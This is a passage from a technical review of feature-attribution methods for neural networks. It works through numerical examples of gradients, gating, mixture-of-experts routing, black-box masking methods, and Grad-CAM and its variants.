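### Where pullbacks helped

Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced the gradient with the softened pullback in four methods: saliency without the absolute value, SmoothGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad called FusionGrad that also adds noise to the weights, and gradient ascent. Gradient ascent changes the image in several steps to raise the score and uses the total change as the map. They compared the two versions of each method on 1,000 ImageNet images with five measures and three networks, which makes 60 comparisons. Of the three networks, only the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) has attention.

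| Network | Pullback better | Pullback worse | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| VGG11 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| PVT | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 7 | 7 |

(The paper's text gives five worse and two unclear results for PVT, but its detailed table has four and three.)

Results for a single backward pass show how much the improvement varied. Infidelity is the error in predicting how the score changes when patches of the image change. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map after a small change to the image. Monotonicity measures whether pixels with larger attributions also affect the score more. Lower is better for infidelity and sensitivity, and higher is better for monotonicity. Each cell gives the result for the gradient, then for the pullback.

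| Network | Infidelity | Sensitivity | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.3 → 6.0 | 0.95 → 0.12 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| VGG11 | 100.1 → 16.3 | 0.90 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| PVT | 8.9 → 6.3 | 1.03 → 1.07 | 0.19 → 0.16 |

The largest gains come from the two convolutional networks. Without softening, the pullback in these networks is just the gradient, so the gains are evidence for softening, not for holding gates fixed. PVT is a more direct test of fixed gates, because Satkiewicz and colleagues left its smooth gates and attention weights unchanged. The improvement on PVT was smaller, and two of the three measures in the table got worse.

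Five of the seven worse results were for monotonicity, and five of the seven came from SmoothGrad or FusionGrad. These two methods already average over noise, so softening may have helped them less.

Gradient ascent with pullbacks, which Satkiewicz and colleagues call PullbackAscent, had the lowest infidelity on all three networks. But its maps for the correct class and a random other class were more alike than those from ordinary gradient ascent, with a correlation on ResNet50 of 0.21 instead of almost 0. They suggest that this is because the classes share visual features. They also show that the method can add ostrich-like necks and beaks to photographs without an ostrich. This helps show what the network associates with ostriches, but it makes it harder to tell from the map what the network found in the original photograph.

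The comparison included integrated gradients and DeepLIFT but not LRP or Grad-CAM, so it can't show whether pullbacks improve on earlier rules for fixed gates or on internal methods.

### What a fixed gate hides

Holding a gate fixed gives no credit to the inputs that set it, unless they also contribute to the signal. Consider a model with a signal s and a cue c that opens a gate:

f = s · σ(10c − 5)

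With s = 2 and c = 1, the gate is 0.993 and the output is 1.99. Without the cue, the gate would be 0.007 and the output close to zero.

| Method | Signal s | Cue c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate held fixed | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Gradient × input | 1.99 | 0.13 | 2.12 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Setting one input to zero | 1.99 | 1.97 | 3.96 |

When the gate is held fixed, the attributions sum exactly to the output but miss the cue. Gradient × input does little better, because the gate is saturated and so its gradient is close to zero.

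In a language model, the attention weights can contain the most interesting part of a decision, such as why the model took a name from one sentence and not from another. Attribution that holds these weights fixed traces the name back to its source but doesn't explain the choice. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) raises the same objection for a medical imaging model whose attention weights are the product of a signal and a gate. It divides the relevance between the signal and the gate in proportion to their absolute values.

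The subtraction test for LSTMs could not detect this fault. Arras, Osman and colleagues left out markers showing which numbers to use, because they considered it unclear how much relevance a marker should get. They then counted any relevance outside the two numbers as an error, which favours a rule that ignores gates. Occlusion placed about 75% of its attribution on the other positions. Those inputs may have influenced the gates, but the result could also come from the blank positions that occlusion creates, which the LSTMs had never seen.

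Many inputs affect both the gate and the signal, so they still receive some credit. Arras, Osman and colleagues assigned no relevance to the gates when they explained why their LSTM rated phrases like "not good" as negative, but the negation still received an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4.

Another option is to change the model. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* proposes an LSTM whose gates have no direct connection to the current input. New information can then enter the memory only through the signal, although earlier inputs can still affect the gates through the network's previous outputs.

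Gates are the best support so far for Fel's premise that gradients do not fully exploit the architecture. Gradient × input treats both factors of a product alike, while the rules for fixed gates use the knowledge that one factor is a gate. But LRP and pullbacks apply this knowledge back to the pixels, so it is not a reason to stop at a hidden layer. Grad-CAM also multiplies activations by gradients and has no special rule for gates, so any gates between its chosen layer and the score can distort its weights too. In ResNet50, only average pooling and a linear layer follow the last feature maps, so there are no gates after them.

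For an existing model, when an attribution map treats a gate as fixed, a second map can explain the gate's value. The network computes that value, so we can treat it as a score and attribute it to the inputs separately. In the example, integrated gradients from c = 0 attributes the gate's rise from 0.007 to 0.993 to the cue. A large transformer has far too many attention weights to explain them all this way, so someone has to choose which ones to examine.

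## Hard choices that leave no usable gradient

Unlike a smooth gate, a hard choice makes the model run one part of the network and skip another. A small change in the input usually leaves the choice as it was, but when the choice does change, the score can jump.

Mixture-of-experts models, hard attention and decision trees all contain such choices. Words as inputs cause a related problem.

### What the backward pass sees of a top-k choice

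A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, but runs only a few of them for each word piece or image patch. A router gives every expert a score, and a top-k operator keeps the k experts with the highest scores. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, use, the layer's output is

y = Σⱼ zⱼ · πⱼ · fⱼ(x)

Here fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, and πⱼ is its weight, which comes from a softmax over the router scores. The selection mask zⱼ is 1 for the selected experts and 0 for the rest. By the product rule, the derivative with respect to a router score rᵢ has two parts:

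∂y/∂rᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼ · fⱼ(x) · ∂πⱼ/∂rᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼ · fⱼ(x) · ∂zⱼ/∂rᵢ

The mask depends only on the ranking of the router scores. A small enough change in the scores doesn't change the mask unless there is a tie for the last selected place, so the mask's derivative is zero everywhere except at such a tie, where it doesn't exist. Standard software treats the mask as a constant and computes only the first sum.

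The backward pass therefore still captures how the selected experts respond to the input and how their weights change, but not what would happen if a different expert were selected. Suppose three experts have router scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, and the layer keeps only the highest-scoring one. The softmax weights are 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. If the first expert outputs 10 and the second would output 2, the layer's output is 0.49 × 10 = 4.90. The gradient for the second router score is −2.17, because raising that score takes some weight from the first expert. Based on this gradient, raising the score by 0.2 should lower the output by 0.43, but the second expert overtakes the first and the output falls by 3.9, to 0.99.

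Hard attention can leave the scores that select positions with no gradient. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, trained a small language model in which each position could attend to only 64 of 512 positions. Separate gate scores decided which 64 and had no other effect, so their gradient was exactly zero and training could not improve them. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 71.22 with these gates and 71.24 with random ones. Soft gates restored the gradient, but learned gates then beat random ones by only 2.2%.

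Attribution depends on where in the network the jump occurs. In the earlier model that scores 5 if the third pixel is brighter than 0.5, the saliency of every pixel is zero. But if a hidden unit makes that comparison and outputs 1, Grad-CAM applied to the unit multiplies this activation by the score's slope with respect to it, which is 5, and so marks the right place. An internal method loses this advantage if the jump comes after the hidden layer.

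### A model with two experts

The effect on integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a baseline, is easiest to see with one input and two experts:

f(x) = 2x if x ≤ 0.5, and 10x if x > 0.5

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the score rises from 0 to 10. The slope is 2 on the first half of the path and 10 on the second half, so integrated gradients returns the average, 6. The missing 4 is the jump at x = 0.5, where the score goes from 1 to 5.

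Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, give the general rule for a path that crosses a limited number of jumps:

f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps

Taking the slope at more points brings the estimate closer to the integral, which is 6 here. It never recovers the jump.

We can also hold the routing fixed. If we use the expert chosen at x = 1 for the whole path, the function is 10x and integrated gradients returns 10. This matches the real rise in the score only because both experts give 0 at the baseline. If the first expert computed 2x + 1 instead, the real score would rise by 9, from 1 to 10, but the method would still return 10.

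### Routing in language models

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) compared the two ways of handling routing in OLMoE-1B-7B, a public mixture-of-experts language model. The model answered 60 general-knowledge questions in at most 16 tokens (words or word pieces) each. Nguyen then applied integrated gradients to the score of every generated token, using all-zero input vectors as the baseline. In one version, the router chose experts afresh at each point on the path. In the other, Nguyen replayed the choice made for the real input and let only the experts' weights vary.

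The attributions should add up to the change in the score. The residual is the size of the mismatch as a percentage of that change, and it can exceed 100%. These are the medians:

| Steps on the path | Routing recomputed | Routing held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Holding the routing fixed gave a lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200 steps. Nguyen concludes that the choice of experts is the main source of the error. A bug is unlikely to be the cause, because the same code gave the exact answer on a linear model.

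However, we can't infer the size of the jumps from this table. In the two-expert model, the residual settles at 40% as the number of steps grows. In OLMoE, it rose and then fell, so the sum had probably not converged even at 200 steps. Fixing the routing also changes the function, and the new function may be easier to integrate.

The remaining 17% probably comes partly from using too few steps, since the residual was still falling, and low-precision arithmetic may have added to it. In pilot runs on two other models, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen1.5-MoE, fixing the routing changed the residual a lot but didn't bring it down to a low, steady level.

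Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model, which fills in a row of masked positions over several rounds. The order of filling is also a hard choice, but the model makes it during generation, and the attribution replays it. The base version's residual fell from 97% with one step to 26% with 128 and 18% with 256. An instruction-tuned version reached 13% with 2,048 steps, with small rises as the number of steps increased. Steerling and OLMoE differ in much more than their hard choices, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. But Steerling does show that a residual of nearly 20% at around 200 steps can arise without any routing on the path.

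The ranking of tokens can still be useful when the residual is large. With routing recomputed, removing tokens in order of attribution did better than removing them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens, though random order is an easy baseline to beat.

Xu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that jumps cause the error. They replaced experts in two or three layers of two recent models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and tried to predict how the gap between two answers' scores would change. This attributes the score to experts rather than input words, but later routers can still jump. The prediction used first and second derivatives at five points between the old expert's output and the new one's.

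| Model | Later routing | Average effect | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | Free | 0.108 | 0.0553 |
| Qwen3.6 | Fixed | 0.098 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma4 | Free | 0.401 | 0.1215 |
| Gemma4 | Fixed | 0.372 | 0.0014 |

With free routing, the error was about half the average effect on Qwen3.6 and 30% of it on Gemma4. With fixed routing, the error almost vanished, although the effects were nearly as large. On a subset of the replacements, using 20 points instead of 5 left the error on Qwen3.6 at 0.0569 and lowered it on Gemma4 only from 0.115 to 0.113. The formula predicts this pattern if jumps cause the error.

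Xu and colleagues then added an estimate of which experts the later layers would switch to. On one set of exam questions, this reduced the error by 60% on Qwen3.6 and 47% on Gemma4. But the estimate currently takes more compute than replacing the experts and running the model, which gives the exact answer.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a loan applicant earns more than $40,000, and gives the same score to everyone with the same results. The score's derivative is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist.

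Lenders often combine trees with neural networks, and US rules require them to explain their decisions. For such models, *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) adds back the jumps that gradients miss. The method follows a straight path from a reference applicant to the real one, applies ordinary integrated gradients between thresholds, and credits each jump to the variable whose threshold the path crosses. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that if the path crosses several thresholds at the same point, the method divides the jump using Shapley values, the economics method described earlier, which averages over the possible orders.

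The attributions now add up to the change in the score, but they depend on which threshold the path meets first. Suppose a tree gives 0 points to anyone earning $40,000 or less, 3 points to anyone earning more, and 5 points if they also have savings above $10,000. The reference applicant earns $20,000 and has no savings. Two applicants each earn $60,000 and score 5:

| Savings | Credit for income | Credit for savings |
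|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 5 | 0 |
| $12,000 | 3 | 2 |

For the first applicant, the path crosses the savings threshold while income is still too low for savings to matter, so the method attributes the later jump entirely to income. It therefore attributes more to savings for the applicant who has saved less.

This method doesn't carry over directly to a mixture of experts. Merrill and colleagues prove that their division of credit is the only one that satisfies their axioms, but the proof requires each threshold to depend on a single variable, and a router's boundary usually depends on many. We could replace the jump at the boundary with a steep ramp and integrate over that, but different ramps divide the credit differently.

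### Words as inputs

A language model's score has no derivative with respect to a token's identity, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". But the model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, and the score does have a derivative with respect to those numbers. Gradient × input and integrated gradients therefore compute an attribution for each number in the embedding, and adding these up gives one attribution per token.

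The gradient with respect to a word's embedding shows how the score responds when the embedding moves slightly, which can differ greatly from how it responds when we swap the word. Suppose a model rates how emotional a word is by squaring a one-number embedding, with "great" at 1 and "awful" at −1. The slope at "great" is 2, so the gradient predicts that changing the word to "awful" would lower the score by 4. The actual change is 0, since both words score 1.

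Integrated gradients has a similar weakness because, as Nguyen points out, the straight line it follows between two embeddings passes through points that don't correspond to any token. Other researchers have proposed paths that stay closer to real words, and these paths give different attributions.

### Holding the choice fixed

Fixing the routing shows which inputs contributed to the score, given the experts that the model used. It requires little extra work because the software only has to store the selection. But as with a fixed gate, it can't show why the router chose those experts.

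Why the router chose a route can matter in practice. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that training evaluates only the route the model takes. For uncertain tokens in hard reasoning problems, they found routes that the router didn't pick but that had lower prediction error and used the same amount of compute. An attribution that holds the route fixed can't reveal such a mistake.

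*RouterInterp* (2026) explains the choice of experts separately. For a layer that selects k experts, it defines an expert's routing margin as its router score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts. The expert is selected if the margin is positive. The margin changes continuously, unlike the selection, so a gradient can estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the margin. This estimate doesn't show how much the selection affected the final score.

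Generated text involves the same trade-off. A language model makes a hard choice each time it writes a token, and that token becomes part of the input for the next one. In Nguyen's experiment, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. The question also influenced those earlier tokens, so its lower share doesn't mean that it mattered less.

### Straight-through gradients

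A straight-through gradient keeps the hard choice in the forward pass but differentiates a smooth stand-in during the backward pass. Zhao and colleagues replace the mask z with

stopgrad(z − m) + m

where m is the stand-in and stopgrad tells the software to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. The value is still z, but the derivative is that of m.

The result depends on the stand-in. Take the model that gives 5 if a pixel is brighter than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, at a brightness of 0.9:

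| Stand-in for the threshold | Slope at 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Straight line with slope 1 | 5 |
| Sigmoid with steepness 10 | 0.88 |
| Sigmoid with steepness 100 | 0.00 |

All three leave the model's output unchanged, so the output can't tell us which slope to use.

Zhao and colleagues have a better reason for their choice of m. During training, their router draws experts at random, favoring those with high router scores, and m is the exact probability that it draws a given expert. But an ordinary model always takes the top k experts, so the same gradient would describe a random router that the model doesn't have.

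Straight-through gradients were designed for training, where a rough direction for improving the router can be enough. He, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* that one such method, which estimates updates for experts the router skipped, gives biased gradients. An attribution map made with straight-through gradients shows how the score would respond if the choice were soft, so we can't claim that it describes the model as it runs.

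### Slopes from scores alone

SmoothGrad returns zero at a jump, although the blurred model has a slope there. We can estimate that slope without differentiating anything:

∇f_σ(x) = E[(f(x + ε) − f(x)) · ε] / σ²

The formula multiplies each random change to the input by the resulting change in the score. For a step function that is 0 up to x = 0 and 1 above it, with σ = 1, each noisy copy of x = 0 contributes its noise ε if ε is positive and 0 otherwise. The average is about 0.40, which is the blurred model's slope at x = 0. Averaging the software's gradients gives 0 however many copies we use.

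Robotics researchers face the same choice, because contact between objects makes simulation results jump. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that averaged gradients are biased at jumps, while estimates from function values are unbiased but often noisy. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp doesn't reliably help. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, only about one noisy copy in 2,500 lands on it, so the average gradient over 50 copies will usually be 0. The paper suggests using gradients far from jumps and function values near them. This makes sense because gradients typically give less noisy estimates, as the follow-up *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) notes.

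For the single step, 50 copies give an estimate of 0.40 with a typical error of 0.08. Images are much harder, because noise in every other pixel also changes the score. If a model adds up the 150,000 values of a colour image, every slope is 1, and estimating each slope with a typical error of 0.1 would take about 15 million runs.

### Black-box methods

Black-box methods avoid much of this computation by hiding whole patches instead of adding noise to single pixels. They compare the model's scores with and without parts of the input, so the difference includes any jump between the two.

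- **Occlusion** hides one part at a time and records the drop in the score.
- **LIME** hides random groups of parts and fits a weighted sum to the scores. The weight of each part is its attribution. For images, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Fel points out that this treats the score as a sum of independent contributions.
- **Shapley values** average over orders here too, revealing one part at a time. An exact calculation needs the score for every possible combination of parts.
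- **RISE**, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, hides random cells of a coarse grid, with soft edges and random shifts. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts it, a pixel's attribution is essentially the average prediction when that pixel is included.
- **Sobol indices** measure how much of the variation in the score depends on a part, including its interactions with other parts. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, compare pairs of masked images that differ in only one cell. Their masks can also dim a cell partly.

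A small example shows how much the methods' results differ. A model scores a film review 1 if it contains "great" or "superb", and 0 otherwise. The review is "great superb film". The random methods hide each word half the time, and LIME weights all samples equally.

| Method | "great" | "superb" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
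| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sobol, with interactions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Occlusion gives both words a score of zero, because either word is enough without the other. RISE gives "film" 0.75 although the word has no effect, because 0.75 is the average score over all the masks, so only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful. Sobol indices have no sign, so they would be the same if the two words lowered the score. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a version that takes its sign from occlusion.

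The number of model runs depends on the settings:

| Method | Setting for one image | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 64-pixel window moved 8 pixels at a time | about 440 |
| LIME | Used by Petsiuk and colleagues | 1,000 |
| Shapley values | Exact, on a 7-by-7 grid | about 563 trillion |
| RISE | VGG16 | 4,000 |
| RISE | ResNet50 | 8,000 |
| Sobol | 11-by-11 grid | 3,936 |

The Sobol figure comes from the formula N(d + 2), with d = 121 cells and N = 32 samples. Exact Shapley values take too much computation even on a coarse grid, so software estimates them from a sample of combinations. RISE also estimates from a sample, and Petsiuk and colleagues report that this sometimes makes its maps noisy. RISE's settings have changed little since 2018. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid.

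Black-box methods require many runs, lose fine detail, and test the model on inputs with parts missing. In a mixture-of-experts model, masking an image may also send it to different experts, in which case the change in score reflects both the lost information and the switch of experts.

Anyone with access to the router can separate the input's direct effect from the effect of switching experts by running each masked input twice, once with free routing and once with the original experts. In the two-expert model, lowering x from 1 to 0.4 reduces the score from 10 to 0.8. With the original expert, the score would fall only to 4, so the switch accounts for 3.2 of the 9.2-point drop.

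## Class activation maps and what they take from the architecture

Fel argues that internal methods are more faithful because they use the network's structure. Class activation mapping (CAM), which Grad-CAM generalises, is the clearest case for this. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that if an image classifier ends in two particular steps, its score splits exactly into one contribution for each position in the last feature maps.

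The first step, global average pooling, replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. The second is a linear layer, which multiplies each average by a weight for the class and adds up the results. If Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, wₖ is the map's weight and Z is the number of positions, the score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

Both steps are sums, so we can combine the feature maps first and average over the positions afterwards:

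S = (1/Z) Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)

M is the class activation map. Here is an example with two feature maps and three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| CAM | 6 | −2 | −1 | 1 | |

The score is 2 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 1, which is also the average of the map. Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's bias to zero, which had little or no effect on accuracy. If a network keeps its bias, the average of the map equals the score minus the bias.

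The split is exact because nothing nonlinear comes after the last feature maps. Many networks of the time had several fully connected layers there, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild them. They removed those layers from AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, along with some convolutional layers, and added a new convolution, global average pooling and a linear layer. They then trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. They reported a typical accuracy loss of 1–2%, but the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. A CAM from one of these networks explains the rebuilt network and may not explain the original.

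The choice of pooling also affects what a network learns. With average pooling, a network can raise a score by responding to every part of an object, whereas with maximum pooling one strong response is enough. When Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet both ways, the two versions classified about equally well, but the one with average pooling located objects slightly better.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM removes the need to rebuild the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the linear layer's weight with the average derivative of the score over a feature map:

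αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p))

In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, the derivative is wₖ/Z at every position, and so is its average. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM divided by Z. Rescaling the map for display removes this constant factor.

In the example, the ReLU removes the −1 that counts as evidence against the class, so Grad-CAM gives (2, 0, 0), which adds up to 2 although the score is 1. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted to see only what supports the class, and because negative values often belong to other objects in the image. Without it, the error in locating objects on ImageNet rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. To show the evidence against a class, they reverse the sign of the gradient and make a second map.

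ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet already end in global average pooling and one linear layer. For a given class, Grad-CAM at the last feature maps of such a network uses the same weights for every image, so only the activations vary. The backward pass only recovers weights that can be read directly from the last layer.

### When the derivative varies with position

Other networks, such as VGG16, have fully connected layers after the last feature maps, and these can treat each position differently. Averaging the derivative then loses information. Suppose one feature map has two positions, A = (3, 1), and the score is A₁ − A₂ = 2. The derivatives are 1 and −1, so their average is 0 and Grad-CAM returns a blank map.

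Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own derivative instead:

HiResCAM(p) = Σₖ Aₖ(p) · ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

In the example, this gives (3, −1), which adds up to the score. (For display, they also set negative values to zero.)

Readers can easily see that something is wrong when the map is blank, but other errors are harder to notice. If the score is 2A₁ − A₂, the average derivative is ½ and Grad-CAM gives (1.5, 0.5), so the second position appears to raise the score when it actually lowers it. HiResCAM gives (6, −1). If the score is A₁ alone, Grad-CAM again gives (1.5, 0.5), although the score doesn't depend on the second position.

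The last case can arise in real networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most CAM-based methods still gave positive attributions there. Draelos and Carin give an example from a network that detected abnormalities in chest scans. For two lung findings, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM maps of the same network highlighted the lungs.

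Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM shows exactly which positions raised the score, under two conditions:

- Only one fully connected layer comes after the convolutional part of the network.
- HiResCAM uses the feature maps that feed into that layer.

Under these conditions the score is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, and HiResCAM computes the terms of that sum. This is gradient × input applied to a hidden layer, and it is exact for the same reason as in the investment example. With several fully connected layers, or at an earlier layer, the derivative holds only near the current activations. HiResCAM then has the same problems as gradient × input, including saturation, and Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for these cases.

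They also measured how far Grad-CAM maps were from the positions that two networks used. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 by definition, because the reference was the same weighted sum that HiResCAM computes. The networks were variants of ResNet and DenseNet without the usual global average pooling, which would have made the two methods' maps identical.

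Selvaraju and colleagues had little reason to notice the problem in their own tests, because the error in locating objects changed only from 59.65% to 59.96% when they replaced the average derivative with the largest one.

### Variants and the derivatives they need

Several later methods change how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps, and some use no derivatives at all.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) aims to cover several objects of the same class better. It gives more weight to some positions than to others when it combines the derivatives of a feature map. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) writes out the formula:

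αₖ = Σₚ cₖ(p) · ReLU(∂Y/∂Aₖ(p))

cₖ(p) = Y″ / (2Y″ + Y‴ · Σ Aₖ)

Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives of the output Y with respect to Aₖ(p), and the last sum runs over all positions in the feature map. To avoid the zero divided by zero that the ordinary score S would give in a ReLU network, *Grad-CAM++* uses Y = exp(S). If g is the slope of S, the three derivatives of Y are Y·g, Y·g² and Y·g³, and the coefficient simplifies to

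cₖ(p) = 1 / (2 + g · Σ Aₖ)

The method's second and third derivatives come entirely from the exponential and contain no information about the network beyond the slope g, so the method needs only one ordinary backward pass.

In a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM reduces to CAM, but Grad-CAM++ does not. Grad-CAM++ gives a feature map with average F and positive weight w the weight w/(2 + wF), apart from a factor that all feature maps share, so the more a feature map contributes to the score, the more its weight is lowered. Feature maps with negative weights get zero.

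Eshghi and colleagues, who reviewed 57 papers on CAM methods, describe several ways to choose the weights besides Score-CAM's masking of the image. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, as HiResCAM does, but drops negative derivatives. Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and uses the drop in the score as that map's weight. Eigen-CAM projects the activations onto their main direction of variation, using neither derivatives nor scores.

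The next table shows what these methods give for A = (3, 1) and a score of A₁ − A₂. The maps are scaled so that their largest value is 3.

| Method | Derivatives needed | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | First, averaged over positions | (0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM++ | First, plus second and third from the exponential | (3, 1) |
| LayerCAM | First, at each position, positive only | (3, 0) |
| HiResCAM | First, at each position | (3, −1) |
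| Ablation-CAM | None | (3, 1) |
| Score-CAM | None | (3, 1), if its weight is positive |
| Eigen-CAM | None | (3, 1) |

In this example, a method with one weight per feature map can only return a multiple of (3, 1), whatever the weight is, so computing the weight without derivatives doesn't help. LayerCAM and HiResCAM do better because they use a separate derivative for each position.

Methods without derivatives have other drawbacks. Score-CAM runs the network once for every feature map, and the last layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 of them. ReciproCAM, which changes the feature maps directly instead of masking the image, was 148 times as fast as Score-CAM, according to Eshghi and colleagues. Eigen-CAM needs little computation, but its map is the same for every class, so it can't explain why a network scored "greyhound" higher than "whippet".

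### Recent methods

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, explain that Grad-CAM's averaging assumes a feature map matters equally at every position. Their method keeps a spatial pattern instead. It arranges the derivatives for all positions and feature maps in one table, splits the table into patterns ordered by strength, and multiplies the activations by the strongest few. Keeping all the patterns gives HiResCAM. With only one pattern shared by all feature maps, the strongest pattern always approximates the derivatives at least as well as Grad-CAM's flat one. The two approximations are equally good when the flat pattern is itself the strongest, as it is just before global average pooling.

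The strongest pattern contained only 30–35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values), and the first five contained 63–69%. But the shortened version located objects better than the full gradient. On brain scans, its maps put 2.19 times as much weight on the tumour as an even map would, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. A map that locates objects better is therefore not necessarily more faithful, since the shortened version discards part of the gradient and so describes less accurately how the score responds to small changes in the activations.

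Finer-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues also review, explains the difference between the scores of the target class and a similar class, rather than the target score alone. In a network with a CAM ending, the result is the target class's CAM minus the similar class's CAM. Suppose two bird species both have a weight of 5 for a feature map that detects beaks, but for a feature map that detects a wing patch, the first species has a weight of 3 and the second has a weight of 0. The ordinary CAM for the first species may highlight the beak most strongly, but subtracting the second species' CAM cancels out the beak and leaves only the wing patch.

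Using the target class's probability instead of its score has a similar effect. With only two classes, the derivative of that probability is proportional to the difference between the classes' weights, so Grad-CAM applied to the probability gives the same map as Finer-CAM, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values.

ShapleyCAM adds second derivatives to the weights. As with Grad-CAM++, these derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network unless the score passes through a curved function before differentiation.

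Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, go back to changing the network, as Zhou and colleagues did. Their last layer has a fixed group of feature maps for each class, and the class's score is the average of all the values in its group. The derivative of the score with respect to these values is constant within the group and zero outside it, so averaging the group's feature maps gives the Grad-CAM map. One forward pass produces the maps for all classes, with no backward pass. Farvardin and Chapman also limit how much each layer can change the features, so that maps from earlier layers show how the evidence develops. In a photograph of a stork, the early maps responded to the grass, and this response faded after the ninth layer.

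### Why the maps are smooth

Grad-CAM maps lack the speckle of saliency maps partly because the backward pass stops early. In ResNet50 it never reaches the layers that add a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, and the derivative at the last feature maps is constant across each map, so Grad-CAM's averaging has no noise to remove. In VGG16 the derivative varies with position, and the averaging removes that variation.

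People can see the effect of Grad-CAM's averaging. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the same network. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14%. Grad-CAM's maps looked smoother because averaging removed differences that affected the score.

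The rest of the smoothness comes from enlarging the map. ResNet50's 7-by-7 grid has only 49 values for the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. Grad-CAM enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells and would produce a smooth map even from 49 random numbers. If neighbouring cells have the values 4 and 0, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 2, although the network computed no separate value for that pixel.

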